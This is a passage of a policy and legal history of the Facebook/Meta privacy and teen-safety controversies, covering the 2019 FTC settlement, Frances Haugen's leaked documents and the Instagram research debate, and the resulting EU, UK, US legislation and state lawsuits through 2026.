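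Chopra (2019) argued in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* that Facebook had broken the order because it made its money by collecting data to target advertisements, and that the settlement left that business model unchanged. He thought Facebook's potential liability, counting civil penalties and unjust gains, was probably far more than $5 billion, and objected that his colleagues had cited no analysis of those gains. He also criticised the legal protection for Facebook's executives, given that the company had resisted handing over documents from Zuckerberg's files. The other dissenter, Rebecca Slaughter, wanted to take the company to court. MIT Technology Review's *Forget the fine, we should have taken Facebook to court* noted that Facebook's share price rose when news of the fine leaked.

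The FTC majority replied that they would have won less in court. Simons, Phillips and Wilson (2019), in *Statement of Chairman Joe Simons and Commissioners Noah Joshua Phillips*, put the penalty at about 23 per cent of Facebook's 2018 profit. They wrote that the largest penalty a court had awarded in a comparable FTC case was $168 million, although the theoretical maximum in that case was over $727 billion. They also held that it was up to Congress to limit how much data a company may collect.

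The majority were probably right about what they could have won at trial. They had a weaker defense of the release from liability, which covered every breach of the 2012 order before June 2019, including any the FTC had not yet found. They called such releases a normal part of settlement bargaining. *FTC Democrat Tells States* (Brody and Larson, 2019) reported that Chopra later urged state attorneys general to pursue Facebook themselves.

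The order has given the FTC continuing leverage over Meta. In 2023 the agency proposed tightening the order, partly to stop Meta from profiting from minors' data. In January 2025 the commission rejected several of Meta's arguments against the proposal (Ferguson, 2025, *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*).

### The other payments

The SEC announced a separate $100 million settlement on the same day as the FTC. Facebook had told investors that developers might misuse data, although it had known since 2015 that one had. The SEC also objected that the company had told reporters it had found no evidence of wrongdoing. Its spokesperson said this to The Intercept in 2017. As in the FTC case, the charge concerned a false statement and did not depend on how well the targeting worked.

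In Britain the ICO fined Facebook £500,000, the maximum under the law that applied before the GDPR took effect. Facebook appealed, then settled and paid in full in November 2019 without admitting liability. The ICO had begun its wider inquiry into political uses of data in 2017, so it would probably have examined Cambridge Analytica even without the newspaper reports, though perhaps not Facebook's role.

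Private lawsuits took longer to settle. In December 2022, Meta agreed to pay $725 million to American users who said it had shared their data without consent, and payments began in 2025. Shareholders sued Zuckerberg and other directors and officers in Delaware, alleging among other things that the company had overpaid the FTC to protect Zuckerberg from personal liability. The parties settled in July 2025, on the second day of the trial, for $190 million payable to Meta itself.

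### California's privacy law

California passed the Consumer Privacy Act in June 2018, three months after the story broke, but the campaign for it had begun earlier. Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, had proposed a privacy law in 2017 and was paying to put it to a public vote. Facebook, Google and several telecoms companies funded the opposition.

The scandal weakened that opposition. Facebook stopped funding it in April 2018, while Zuckerberg was testifying to Congress, and in May Mactaggart submitted more than 600,000 signatures, well over the number he needed. He then offered to withdraw the measure if the legislature passed an acceptable law by 28 June. Companies disliked the resulting bill but preferred it to the ballot measure, which would have given consumers broader rights to sue and been much harder for legislators to amend. Both houses passed the bill with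 no votes against, and the governor signed it on the deadline.

The Act lets Californians find out what data a company holds about them, have it deleted and forbid its sale. Legislators named Cambridge Analytica in the Act's opening findings and wrote that the affair had increased people's desire for privacy controls. The Act's provisions are weaker evidence of the affair's influence, since Mactaggart's proposal already included the right to forbid sales. Wylie's disclosure probably made a law more likely and increased its majority, but the threat of a public vote explains why legislators acted within days. Congress faced no such deadline. It questioned Zuckerberg for two days in April 2018, but in 2022 the Congressional Research Service still described a general privacy law as a proposal.

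## The Facebook documents of 2021 and the dispute over what they proved

In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* began publishing the Facebook Files, a series of articles about problems Facebook's staff had identified. The source was Frances Haugen, a product manager who had left in May with copies of tens of thousands of pages of internal research and discussion. The best-known article was about teenage girls on Instagram, which Facebook owns. The documents were genuine, and Facebook (renamed Meta that October) soon published some of them itself. People disagreed about whether the documents proved that Instagram harmed teenagers, or only that the company had reason to suspect it and played this down in public.

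### How Haugen copied and released the documents

Haugen, a computer engineer with a Harvard business degree, had worked at Google, Yelp and Pinterest before Facebook recruited her in 2019. According to CBS News' *Whistleblower*, she accepted only on the understanding that she would fight misinformation, after online conspiracy theories had ended one of her friendships. She joined the Civic Integrity team, which dealt with risks to elections. Facebook dissolved the team after the 2020 US election and moved its work to other units. Haugen concluded that the company would not invest enough in safety and began talking to Jeff Horwitz, a *Journal* reporter.

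Much of what Haugen copied was unrelated to her own job. Facebook's staff posted research on an internal version of the social network, and most of it was open to many employees, according to her lawyers, whose account appeared in The Washington Post's *This is how Facebook whistle-blower Frances Haugen took documents from Facebook* (2021). She photographed her screen with a phone, which was less likely to arouse suspicion than downloading files.

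Haugen's last weeks at Facebook were rushed. She had moved to Puerto Rico, then learned that Facebook's staff could not live in a US territory, and decided to leave. In a conversation published as *Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen and WSJ Reporter Jeff Horwitz Reflect* (Hendrix, 2022), Horwitz recalled visiting her there and "pushing" her, although he could not ask her to take particular files. Haugen said his questions helped her see what the public most needed to know. The documents she collected therefore reflect his judgment as well as hers, and are not a representative sample of Facebook's research.

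Haugen's lawyer, John Tye, told The Markup in *The Making of a Modern Whistleblower* (2021) that he first advised her to go to the SEC because filing there would give her Dodd-Frank and Sarbanes-Oxley protections against retaliation. He also thought the SEC was one of the agencies most likely to act. Haugen hesitated because she did not want to become Facebook's adversary, but her lawyers eventually filed at least eight complaints. CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint* shows that the lawyers turned worries about teenagers and ethnic violence into securities claims by comparing Facebook's internal findings with its public statements and accusing it of misleading investors.

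Haugen went to Congress because she wanted new regulation, which the SEC could not provide. She chose Horwitz partly because his earlier reporting on India had convinced her that he cared about Facebook's effects in fragile countries. In an interview that the Deccan Herald carried, she told a columnist that Horwitz was "less sensationalistic" than the alternatives. In October her team gave other news organisations access to the documents. Five state attorneys general also received some of them, but the FTC did not, according to Fortune (2021).

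Tye's organisation, Whistleblower Aid, had spent well over $250,000 on the case by early October, some of it on staff to redact the documents before Congress received them.

### What the documents contained

One complaint was about XCheck, a programme that shielded politicians, celebrities and other prominent users from Facebook's normal enforcement. It covered at least 5.8 million accounts in 2020. Employees wrote in an internal report that these users could break the rules "without any consequences", and that staff reviewed less than 10 per cent of the content concerned. Facebook replied that XCheck was an extra step to make enforcement more accurate, but that is hard to reconcile with such a low review rate. This was among the clearest findings in the collection because Facebook had said publicly that its rules applied equally to everyone.

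Other documents concerned how Facebook ranked posts. In 2018 the company began to favour posts that prompted "meaningful social interactions", such as comments and shares. Its researchers later found that links attracting more negative comments tended to get more traffic. The ranking system had given an "angry" reaction five times the weight of a like, and Facebook did not cut that weight to zero until September 2019. European political parties complained that the 2018 change had pushed them towards negative messages and more extreme policies. Facebook answered that polarisation in the United States had been growing for decades before the company existed. The documents are good evidence of what the system rewarded, but they cannot establish how much it changed whole societies.

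Facebook's moderation was weakest in languages other than English. Employees called its rate of action against hate speech in Afghanistan "worryingly low", and wrote that much anti-Muslim material in India escaped detection because the company lacked software for Hindi and Bengali. Facebook added such software for Hindi in 2020 and for Bengali in 2021. Haugen considered this the most important part of her disclosure, which she said was about "people dying in countries where Facebook is the internet", but American senators gave more attention to teenagers.

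Facebook and Haugen also used different measures of hate speech. She cited an internal estimate that the company acted on only 3 to 5 per cent of it. A Facebook vice president replied that it made up just 0.05 per cent of what users saw. Both figures could be correct, since a company can remove little of the hate speech on its platform even when hate speech is a small part of what users see.

### The slide about one in three teenage girls

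*Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show* (Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2021), published in the *Journal*, quoted a 2019 slide: "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." On 29 September 2021 Facebook released the presentation with notes on how its researchers had arrived at the figure.

The survey covered Instagram users in six countries, aged from 13 to over 65. It concerned 22 "hard life moments", including loneliness, family stress and problems with body image. Each person said whether they had experienced each of six of these, selected at random, in the past 30 days. These first questions did not mention Instagram. People who reported any of the problems then said, for one of them, whether Instagram had made it a lot better, a little better, a little worse or a lot worse, or had made no difference.

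Fewer than 150 teenage girls, across all six countries, answered the follow-up on body image. Of these, 22 per cent said Instagram had made them feel better, 45.5 per cent said it had made no difference, and the remaining third, fewer than 50 girls, said it had made them feel worse. "One in three" therefore refers to girls on Instagram who had reported having a body image problem in the past month, not to all teenage girls or all those who used the app.

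Even a random sample of 150 would have a margin of error of seven or eight percentage points either way. This sample was not random, and the researchers did not correct for people who failed to respond. The question also required girls to judge how they would have felt without Instagram, which is difficult for anyone. The survey could show that some girls blamed the app, but not whether they were right. In its notes, Facebook called the slide's causal wording "myopic".

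The *Journal* included the essential qualification, describing the slide as a summary of research about "teen girls who experience the issues". Others omitted it, including Haugen's SEC complaint, which stated that 13.5 per cent of "teen girls on Instagram" said the app worsened thoughts of suicide and self-injury. *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* (Raychoudhury, 2021), Facebook's official reply, gives figures indicating that this was a percentage of girls who already had such thoughts. Among them, 38 per cent said Instagram helped and 49 per cent said it had no effect.

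### Facebook's rebuttal and the independent critics

Raychoudhury, Facebook's head of research, argued that the *Journal* had picked out the worst results from studies that deliberately highlighted bad results so that product teams could improve the app. On 11 of the 12 problems on the slide, all except body image, more of the affected girls said Instagram had made things better than said it had made them worse. Among girls who had felt lonely, for example, 51 per cent said it helped and 13 per cent said it hurt.

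She also challenged two claims from a separate project, the "Teen Mental Health Deep Dive". One slide stated that teenagers blamed Instagram for rising anxiety and depression, and that this reaction was "unprompted". The finding came from focus groups of 40 teenagers with existing difficulties. According to the notes Facebook published with the presentation, the discussion guide included a question about how social media might make someone's mental health worse, so it is doubtful that the reaction was unprompted.

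The other claim was that 6 per cent of American teenagers with suicidal thoughts, and 13 per cent of British ones, traced those thoughts to Instagram. Only 16 of the roughly 2,500 people surveyed had said so. The percentages were much higher because the researchers had excluded everyone who reported no problems or said that none of their problems had started on Instagram. The academics Fitton, Read and Thompson (2022) reviewed the slides in *Understanding Instagram's Deep Dive into Teen Mental Health* and found that they omitted basic details of procedure, but still thought the material useful for identifying questions to investigate.

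Researchers outside the company had similar doubts. In NPR's *Facebook's own data is not as conclusive as you think* (2021), the psychologist Candice Odgers objected that teenagers have heard from adults and the media that social media is bad for them, and tend to repeat this in surveys. Her study of 2,100 adolescents found almost no link between their use of technology and measures of well-being. In a nationally representative survey by Vicky Rideout, who studies young people's use of media, 43 per cent of respondents said social media usually made them feel better when they were depressed or anxious, and 17 per cent said it made them feel worse. NPR disclosed that Facebook was one of its funders and employed the reporter's husband, but the sample sizes in the article match those in Facebook's notes.

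These surveys did not prove harm, as Facebook said, but they did not prove that Instagram helped anyone either, because the company's favourable figures came from the same small groups and the same kind of question. Facebook had released only two presentations. Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, summarised another leaked study, from February 2021, which surveyed 50,590 people in ten countries. It found that 48 per cent of teenage girls said they often or always compared their appearance with other people's on Instagram. That sample is large enough to answer the complaint about small numbers, though comparing oneself with others is not in itself harm.

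The documents also described an experiment, which can test cause and effect better than a survey. Teenagers had told Facebook that counts of "likes" made them anxious, so the company tried hiding the counts in a project called Daisy. Hiding them did not measurably change well-being, which is evidence against the theory that like counts are one way Instagram does harm. Facebook gave users the option to hide the counts anyway in May 2021, after executives argued that parents and the press would see it as a sign that Instagram cared.

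### What later research found

Studies published since the leak have not settled the question. Luca Braghieri and colleagues (2022) compared American colleges that got Facebook at different times between 2004 and 2006, and found that students' mental health worsened after it arrived. This is better evidence of cause than a survey of opinions, but it concerns college students and a much simpler website. In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies reviewed the research on adolescents and concluded that it did not show that social media changes their health at the population level.

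Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2025) studied Instagram more directly by paying users to deactivate their accounts for several weeks before the 2020 US election. Those who left Instagram reported very slightly better moods than a comparison group, by about 0.04 standard deviations. The benefit appeared mainly among women under 25. However, everyone in the study was an adult, and an election campaign is an unusual time. Court filings made public in 2025 also describe a 2020 Meta study in which people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta said the study's method was flawed.

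Studies that follow the same children over time have produced conflicting results. Jason Nagata and colleagues (2025) studied nearly 12,000 American children from the age of nine or ten and found that increased social media use preceded more symptoms of depression. In January 2026 researchers at the University of Manchester reported on about 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 and found no sign that heavier use led to later anxiety or depression.

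The average effect on teenagers is therefore probably small and may be close to zero. This counts against the strongest interpretations of the leaked slides, but a small average effect can hide serious harm to a minority. Facebook's researchers mostly studied teenagers who were already struggling, and few later studies are large enough for researchers to learn much about that group.

### Evidence of harm and evidence of knowledge

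Haugen's supporters could accept much of this criticism and still argue that Facebook had misled people. In March 2021 a congressional committee asked Mark Zuckerberg about children's mental health, and he replied that research showed social apps could have benefits. In May Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said its effect on teenagers' well-being was probably "quite small". Yet Wells and colleagues reported that senior executives had reviewed the internal research, and that a 2020 presentation to Zuckerberg had cited it.

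Both statements were defensible on the science, but Facebook's August 2021 reply to Senators Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn is harder to defend. They had asked for the company's internal research on young people's mental health. Facebook sent six pages that included none of its studies, and it said it knew of no consensus on how much screen time was too much.

At Haugen's hearing in October, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Protecting Kids Online* (2023), Blumenthal called the documents "powerful proof that Facebook knew its products were harming teenagers" and compared them with the tobacco industry's hidden files on cancer. Rideout rejected the comparison because the evidence against social media is far weaker and social media, unlike cigarettes, can also do good. Blumenthal's wording also went too far, since Facebook could have known its products were harming teenagers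 only if they were. The documents support the more modest claim that Facebook knew some teenagers said Instagram made their problems worse, that its own researchers took this seriously, and that it did not tell people who asked.

The difference matters in law because each kind of case requires different proof. In simplified form, the main American routes are:

| Legal route | Proof of harm to users | Proof of what the company knew |
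|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud | Not required, but the false statement must have mattered to investors | Required: the company knew the statement was misleading, or was reckless about it |
| Government case for deceiving consumers | Usually not required | Often not required, but internal research can show that a public claim was misleading |
| Government case for unfair practices | Required: substantial injury, either actual or likely | Not strictly required, but helps to show that injury was likely |
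| Injury lawsuit by a user | Required: the product caused this person's injury | Usually required: the company knew of the risk or should have known |
| New law | No fixed standard, but courts may demand it if the law restricts speech | Not required, but politically useful |

Haugen's documents best supported cases about misleading statements, and her lawyers used them that way. They gave much weaker support to injury claims, which need medical and scientific evidence about a particular person. Insufficient evidence of harm can also undermine new laws. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children, partly because the state's studies showed only a correlation with aggression.

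A company that studies its own products therefore creates evidence that others can use against it, and can reduce that risk by doing less research or letting fewer people see the results. A former employee told The Washington Post that by late October 2021 Facebook had begun to restrict access to internal documents. Haugen (2021), in *Statement of Frances Haugen*, asked Congress to give outside researchers full access to the company's data. Andrew Przybylski, an Oxford researcher whose findings Facebook's executives had often cited in their defence, also wanted independent scientists to have access.

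## How lawmakers in Brussels, London and Washington used the Facebook documents

Frances Haugen testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 5 October 2021, to a joint committee of the British Parliament on 25 October and to a committee of the European Parliament on 8 November. She drew on the same documents each time, but the three legislatures were at very different stages of making a law.

| | Legislation when she testified | What followed |
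|---|---|---|
| European Union | Digital Services Act, proposed in December 2020, five weeks from a committee vote | Law in October 2022 |
| United Kingdom | Draft Online Safety Bill, published in May 2021, under review by the committee that heard her | Law in October 2023 |
| United States | No comparable bill close to a vote | Kids Online Safety Act, introduced in February 2022 and still not law in early December 2026 |

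### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) sets out what online platforms must do about illegal content and other risks. Its strictest duties apply to platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Much of what Haugen asked for was already in the Commission's proposal. The largest platforms would have to assess the "systemic risks" of their services every year, including those from their recommender systems, which choose what each user sees. They would also have to reduce those risks, pay for independent audits and share data with approved academics. Fines could reach 6 per cent of worldwide turnover.

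Members of the European Parliament had tabled more than 2,000 amendments to the Digital Services Act by the summer of 2021, before the *Wall Street Journal* published anything from the documents. The member states settled their position 17 days after Frances Haugen's hearing in Brussels, so her evidence had little time to affect it. Parliament was easier to influence because its committee did not vote until December and the full chamber voted in January 2022. Its negotiators reached a deal with the member states in April.

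The final law differs from the proposal in several ways relevant to the documents. Under the proposal, a platform had to consider children's rights in general, but it had to examine harm to minors' health or safety only where someone was deliberately manipulating the service, for example with fake accounts. The final version drops that condition and adds serious effects on a person's "physical and mental well-being". The change is relevant because the leaked Instagram research concerned the ordinary working of the app, not manipulation of it. A new article requires platforms that minors can use to give minors a high level of privacy, safety and security, and forbids advertising to them based on profiling.

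Risk assessments must also take account of regional and linguistic differences, and the largest platforms must report how many moderators they have for each official EU language. Haugen had pressed this point in Brussels, arguing that Europe, with its many languages, could push companies towards safer design instead of moderation that works mainly in English. Legislators extended some data access to researchers at non-profit organisations but kept an exception for trade secrets. They tightened the rules on auditors' independence but otherwise left the audit duty much as the Commission had drafted it.

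The clauses on well-being and language are the most likely to reflect Haugen's influence, because they address specific problems the documents revealed. The others have clear earlier origins. Parliament had called for limits on targeted advertising in October 2020. Demand for researcher access had grown in August 2021, when Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its political advertising. Even the language clause has another plausible explanation, since legislators from small countries would have known without Haugen that platforms neglected their languages.

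Officials in Brussels praised Frances Haugen. Anna Cavazzini, who chaired the European Parliament's internal market committee, said the disclosures exposed a conflict between the platform's business model and its users' interests. Thierry Breton, the commissioner in charge of the Digital Services Act, used Haugen's visit to call for its quick adoption. Both already wanted the law, so their praise reveals less about her influence than her advice on one disputed amendment does. Publishers wanted to stop platforms from interfering with news media content, and Haugen warned that disinformation campaigns would exploit such an exemption. Parliament rejected the amendment in January 2022, though groups that track disinformation had also campaigned against it.

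Even without Haugen, the EU would almost certainly have adopted the DSA, including audits and some form of researcher access. She probably made it easier for Parliament to insist on wider duties towards children, and perhaps on the language rules.

### The Online Safety Act

The British government had published its first plans in 2019. Its draft Bill of May 2021 would make platforms assess and reduce the risk of illegal content and content harmful to children, and put Ofcom, the communications regulator, in charge of enforcement. The draft already required companies to consider how their algorithms spread such material.

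Haugen came to London while a committee of both houses was reviewing the draft. Carnegie UK, a foundation that had worked on the proposals, noted that the committee heard more than 50 witnesses and received over 230 written submissions in little more than three months, and that Haugen's revelations broke midway through. She was a prominent witness, but the committee had many other sources of evidence.

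Haugen's most useful evidence to the Joint Committee on the draft Online Safety Bill concerned Facebook's statistics on hate speech. Damian Collins, the chair, asked how the company could report removing 97 per cent of hate speech when its internal documents suggested it found only a few per cent. In the committee's transcript, *Consideration of governments draft Online Safety Bill* (2021), Haugen explained that 97 per cent was the share of removed posts that software had found before any user reported them. The figure did not show how much hate speech stayed up. Collins concluded that a regulator would need to know which questions to ask, because the official statistics were so misleading.

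She also proposed that Facebook publish the results of the experiments it constantly runs on users, and that very large groups be required to moderate every post. She called it a "grave danger" that the Bill covered harm to individuals but left out harm to society. She said that drivers at an American bus company have a public safety number to call, but that at Facebook she had not known where to take her concerns.

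The Joint Committee on the draft Online Safety Bill (2021) reported on 14 December. In the UK Government's *Government response to the Joint Committee report* (2022), ministers said they had adopted 66 of its recommendations. One change that fits Haugen's evidence well concerned criminal penalties for executives whose companies failed to comply with Ofcom's demands for information. The draft had postponed these penalties, but the government now planned to introduce them about two months after the Bill became law. Ofcom could also make a company with a poor risk assessment deal with the risks it had missed while it redid the assessment. Ministers refused to make Ofcom's codes of practice binding, arguing that companies should be free to protect users in other ways.

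Her larger requests mostly failed. The Act defines harm as physical or psychological harm, so it does not cover damage to democracy or social trust as such. It only required Ofcom to study researchers' access to data and issue guidance. Parliament did not give ministers the power to require access until 2025, in a separate law.

British politicians often cited Haugen, but sometimes for things that were already known. In a debate on the report, recorded in the House of Commons' *Draft Online Safety Bill Report* (2022), a committee member said that more than 60 per cent of people who joined groups with extremist content did so on Facebook's recommendation. He then cited Haugen on how the platform's systems promote harm. Collins had pointed out at Haugen's hearing that the *Journal* reported that figure in 2020.

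The death of Molly Russell gave Britain another strong reason to legislate. She was 14 when she killed herself in 2017 after viewing large amounts of material about suicide and self-harm. In September 2022 a coroner found that such content had contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way". Her father campaigned for the Bill throughout. Given the 2019 plans, this campaign and the government's large majority, an Online Safety Act was likely even without Haugen's disclosures. Haugen did not obviously speed it up either. According to PoliticsHome, four prime ministers oversaw the proposals, and almost two years passed between her first appearance and the final Act.

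### The objections on free speech and encryption

The main free speech dispute was over a clause on content that is legal but harmful to adults. The Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank, argued in *Online Safety Bill needs independent scrutiny to protect free speech* that this clause risked state-mandated automated censorship of lawful speech. It said platforms facing large fines would delete anything doubtful, and ministers and Ofcom would have great discretion over what counted as harmful. The fact-checking charity Full Fact welcomed the committee's report but thought questions about free expression remained.

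The committee proposed replacing the clause with what Kinsella (2022), who campaigns against anonymous abuse, described as a narrower but stronger duty on companies to identify and reduce certain risks. Haugen's evidence supported this approach, since she preferred design changes, such as limits on how far a post can spread, to judgments about individual posts. The government first simplified the clause and then, in November 2022, dropped the duties on legal content for adults. It instead required the largest platforms to apply their own terms consistently and give adults tools to filter what they see. It kept the duties on content harmful to children. Critics objected that a platform cannot treat children differently without checking everyone's age.

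Encryption was harder to settle. The Bill let Ofcom order a service to use approved technology to find child abuse images, even in private messages. WhatsApp and Signal, which encrypt messages so that only the sender and recipient can read them, said they would rather leave Britain than weaken that protection, arguing that any system that scans messages on a phone could be abused or hacked. Child safety groups answered that encryption without scanning would hide abuse from the police. In September 2023 a minister told the House of Lords that Ofcom would use the power only where scanning was technically feasible and accurate enough. This eased the dispute, but the power remains in the Act. Haugen had told the London committee that she supported open-source encryption, which outsiders can inspect, but did not trust Facebook's plans for its own.

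### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

European regulators have slowly begun to act on matters that the documents raised. In October 2025 the Commission issued preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok had made it too difficult for researchers to obtain public data. Rules that let approved researchers request internal data took effect the same month, four years after Haugen urged legislators to open Facebook to outside study. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. The US government called the fine censorship, and later that month it barred Breton from entering the country.

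*Global Digital Policy Roundup* (Buza and Galdino de Magalhães Santos, 2026) describes a case closer to the Instagram research. In November 2026 the Commission issued a preliminary finding that TikTok had not properly assessed the risk of its "For You" feed repeatedly showing users, especially minors, similar videos about body image and mental health. The Commission suggested that TikTok stop using viewing time to recommend videos. Haugen had described the same pattern at Facebook in 2021, when she told the British committee that someone looking for healthy recipes could end up with anorexia content. The finding, which TikTok can still contest, applies the widened duty on risk assessment to a different company.

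Meta has settled a more procedural matter with the Commission, which accepted its promise to cut the clicks needed to report illegal content on Facebook and Instagram from 11–20 to two, and to let users give reasons and evidence when they appeal moderation decisions.

The British duties on illegal content took effect in March 2025 and those on children's safety in July. Ofcom's children's safety code tells platforms to keep harmful material out of children's recommendations, which addresses a concern raised by the documents. Its fines, however, have mostly concerned other matters, such as missing age checks on pornography sites. *Global Digital Policy Roundup* (Buza and Yönt Gökcen, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Ofcom fined the provider of a pornography site £730,000, partly over missing age checks, and began investigating the company behind Pornhub. Such cases are simple to prove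 because a site either has an effective age check or does not. Showing that a recommender system harms children is much harder, and the evidence on Instagram described earlier suggests why.

### The Kids Online Safety Act

American senators received Haugen at least as warmly as the Europeans did, but had less legislation to build on. Senators Ed Markey and Richard Blumenthal had proposed a bill on manipulative design for children in 2020, but it had not advanced. In February 2022, Blumenthal and the Republican Marsha Blackburn, who led the subcommittee that heard Haugen, introduced the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA). They cited the leaked research, and the bill addressed harms described in that research, such as eating disorders and compulsive use.

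The Senate bill centres on a "duty of care", which would require platforms to take reasonable care in designing their features to prevent listed harms to minors. The first version would also have given outside researchers access to platforms' data, as Haugen had asked, but the sponsors later replaced this with government-commissioned studies. A bipartisan group of senators announced a separate bill on researcher access in December 2021, but it never came to a vote.

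The Kids Online Safety Act passed its committee unanimously in 2022 and again in 2023 without reaching the Senate floor. Civil liberties and LGBT groups feared that a state attorney general could sue platforms for showing teenagers material about sexuality or gender, by claiming that it caused anxiety or depression. In early 2024 the sponsors removed the states' power to enforce the bill's duty of care and tied that duty more closely to design features. Several large LGBT groups then dropped their opposition, and the Senate passed the bill 91 to 3 that July. Among the three opponents, Ron Wyden, a Democrat, still feared that a future administration would use the law against information on gay and transgender issues, while Rand Paul, a Republican, objected to its effect on speech in general. House Republican leaders had similar doubts and did not hold a vote before the session ended, so the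 sponsors had to start again in 2025.

The House passed its own version on 29 June 2026 by 267 votes to 117, as part of a package called the KIDS Act. The House bill has no duty of care. Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) explains that platforms would instead need "reasonable policies" against a shorter list of harms, including threats of violence, sexual exploitation, drugs, gambling and deceptive financial practices. The House removed depression, anxiety and eating disorders, the harms that had made the Instagram documents famous, but its bill does require controls over features that encourage compulsive use.

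The dispute crosses party lines. Brett Guthrie, the Republican who sponsored the House package, called it a milestone and "not a finish line". Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, told the House that states could still pass stricter laws, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). Blackburn, Blumenthal and Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposed the package. Cantwell argued that it would help companies get existing lawsuits dismissed, and MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill* (2026) quoted Blumenthal calling it "dead in the Senate". The White House, though generally reluctant to regulate technology companies, was discussing with Blackburn a package combining KOSA with limits on some state AI laws.

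The industry preferred the House bill to the Senate's but still objected to it. NetChoice, a trade group for large internet companies, told Roll Call that the House bill improved on the Senate's "disastrous censorship regime" but still treated legal speech as harmful. An industry source said companies know how to work with a "reasonable policies" standard, while courts have had less experience with a duty of care for platforms. Some firms, including Microsoft and Snap, had supported the Senate bill.

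Civil liberties groups rejected both bills. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued in Techdirt that the KIDS Act would lead to age checks for everyone, even though its KOSA section says it does not require them. A company that is liable for what it shows to minors has to find out which users are minors. Supporters of the Senate bill say that it regulates design and leaves users free to search for whatever they like. That is a reasonable answer for autoplay or endless scrolling, which work the same way whatever the content. It is less convincing for recommendations, because any harm depends on whether the feed shows, for example, extreme diets or cookery videos.

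Hagen (2026) reported in *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* that the Senate Commerce Committee approved KOSA unanimously on 5 August 2026. The bill then went to the full Senate, but the House and Senate would still have to reconcile their bills. Neither had become law by early December.

### Why agreement in the hearings did not produce a statute

Senators of both parties agreed in 2021 that Facebook had behaved badly, but agreeing on a rule was harder. Many Republicans thought platforms removed too much speech, while many Democrats thought they removed too little. Their views were closest on children's safety, so Congress concentrated on that and set aside most of the documents on other subjects. Even there, the two sides worried about different material and about who would enforce the law.

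State laws made a federal statute harder to pass, because companies want one national rule that overrides the states, and legislators from states with strong laws resist it. The same dispute had already set back a general privacy bill, which a House committee approved by 53 votes to 2 in July 2022. Californian Democrats feared the bill would weaken their state's law, and it never reached the House floor.

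The First Amendment was a further obstacle that European legislators did not face in the same form. In 2023 a federal judge blocked a Californian law on child-friendly design modelled on a British code. In 2024 the Supreme Court indicated that a platform's choices about what to show users are generally protected expression, though it left open how far this applies to feeds that algorithms build purely from users' behaviour. Members of Congress could therefore point to real legal risks, whether they had doubts about KOSA itself or simply wanted no law.

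Congress has passed narrower measures, such as the Take It Down Act of 2025, which gives platforms 48 hours after a request to remove intimate images posted without consent. Its supporters could describe exactly what content was unlawful and did not need to prove how a recommender system affects teenagers' mental health.

### The same witness before three legislatures

The fourth test of cause compares institutions that received the same disclosure. By this test, Haugen's testimony was clearly not enough to produce a law, since the EU and British legislatures had government-backed texts to work from and passed laws, while the US Congress had no such text and did not. Her testimony was probably not necessary either, because the EU and Britain had both committed to legislation before she copied any documents.

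The United States also differs in its constitution and in how many people can stop a bill, which complicates the comparison. A bill drafted by October 2021 might have failed there anyway, as the Kids Online Safety Act did after 91 senators voted for it. The companies were also American, so European legislators had less reason to worry about damaging a domestic industry.

Haugen's influence on the wording of legislation is easiest to see in KOSA, a Senate bill that has not become law. The leaders of her hearing wrote it within months, and it would hold companies responsible for the harms described in the leaked slides. Her influence is harder to see in the two laws that passed. In the DSA it is limited to a few clauses with several possible sources, and in the Online Safety Act mainly to stronger powers to obtain information. Congress had no draft of its own when the documents came out, so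 it had the most room to write one around them, but also the furthest to go before passing a law.

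## The state lawsuits against Meta and the 2026 settlement

Congress did not pass a children's safety law after Haugen's testimony, but the states could sue under existing consumer protection laws. Their attorneys general began a joint investigation of Instagram in November 2021 and sued Meta in October 2023. In August 2026, eight days into a trial in Oakland, California, Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion and to restrict how teenagers use Facebook and Instagram. It admitted no wrongdoing. Haugen's documents prompted the investigation, but most of the evidence came from files that the states later forced Meta to hand over.

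### From the leak to a lawsuit

In May 2021, before the leak, 44 state attorneys general asked Facebook to drop its plan for a version of Instagram for children under 13. State attorneys general announced their joint investigation on 18 November, two months after the *Wall Street Journal*'s first articles. Tennessee Attorney General Herbert Slatery said in *AG Slatery Leads Nationwide Investigation Into Instagram’s Impact on Young People* (2021) that Instagram was harming young people and that "Meta's own documents show that". He also cited media accounts and testimony to Congress. According to the National Law Review, the investigation covered the techniques Meta used to make young people open the app more often and stay longer.

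On 24 October 2023, 33 states sued Meta in federal court, and nine other attorneys general sued in their own courts. The states in the federal case, 29 by the time of the trial, mainly accused Meta of misleading the public about the safety of its platforms, designing features to drive compulsive use, and collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent, which federal law forbids. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) traces the lawsuit to the investigation, and the investigation to newspaper reports that began with the *Journal*'s.

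### How leaked documents help a lawsuit

An attorney general can demand documents from a company before suing it. Once a case begins, each side must hand over relevant material that the other requests, a process called discovery. Investigators can use both powers more effectively when they know which documents the company has. A request for all research on teenagers can lead to months of argument about its scope, but a leaked slide may show a project's name, its date and the people who worked on it. The leak also makes it hard for the company to deny that the research exists.

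Lawyers usually prefer to use the company's own copy of a document at trial because they have to show that it is authentic, and a defendant can more easily challenge a former employee's photograph of a screen than a file from its own records. Federal rules generally allow plaintiffs to use what employees wrote about their work as evidence against their employer. Plaintiffs normally cannot use confidential communications with lawyers for legal advice, and this exception later led to a dispute.

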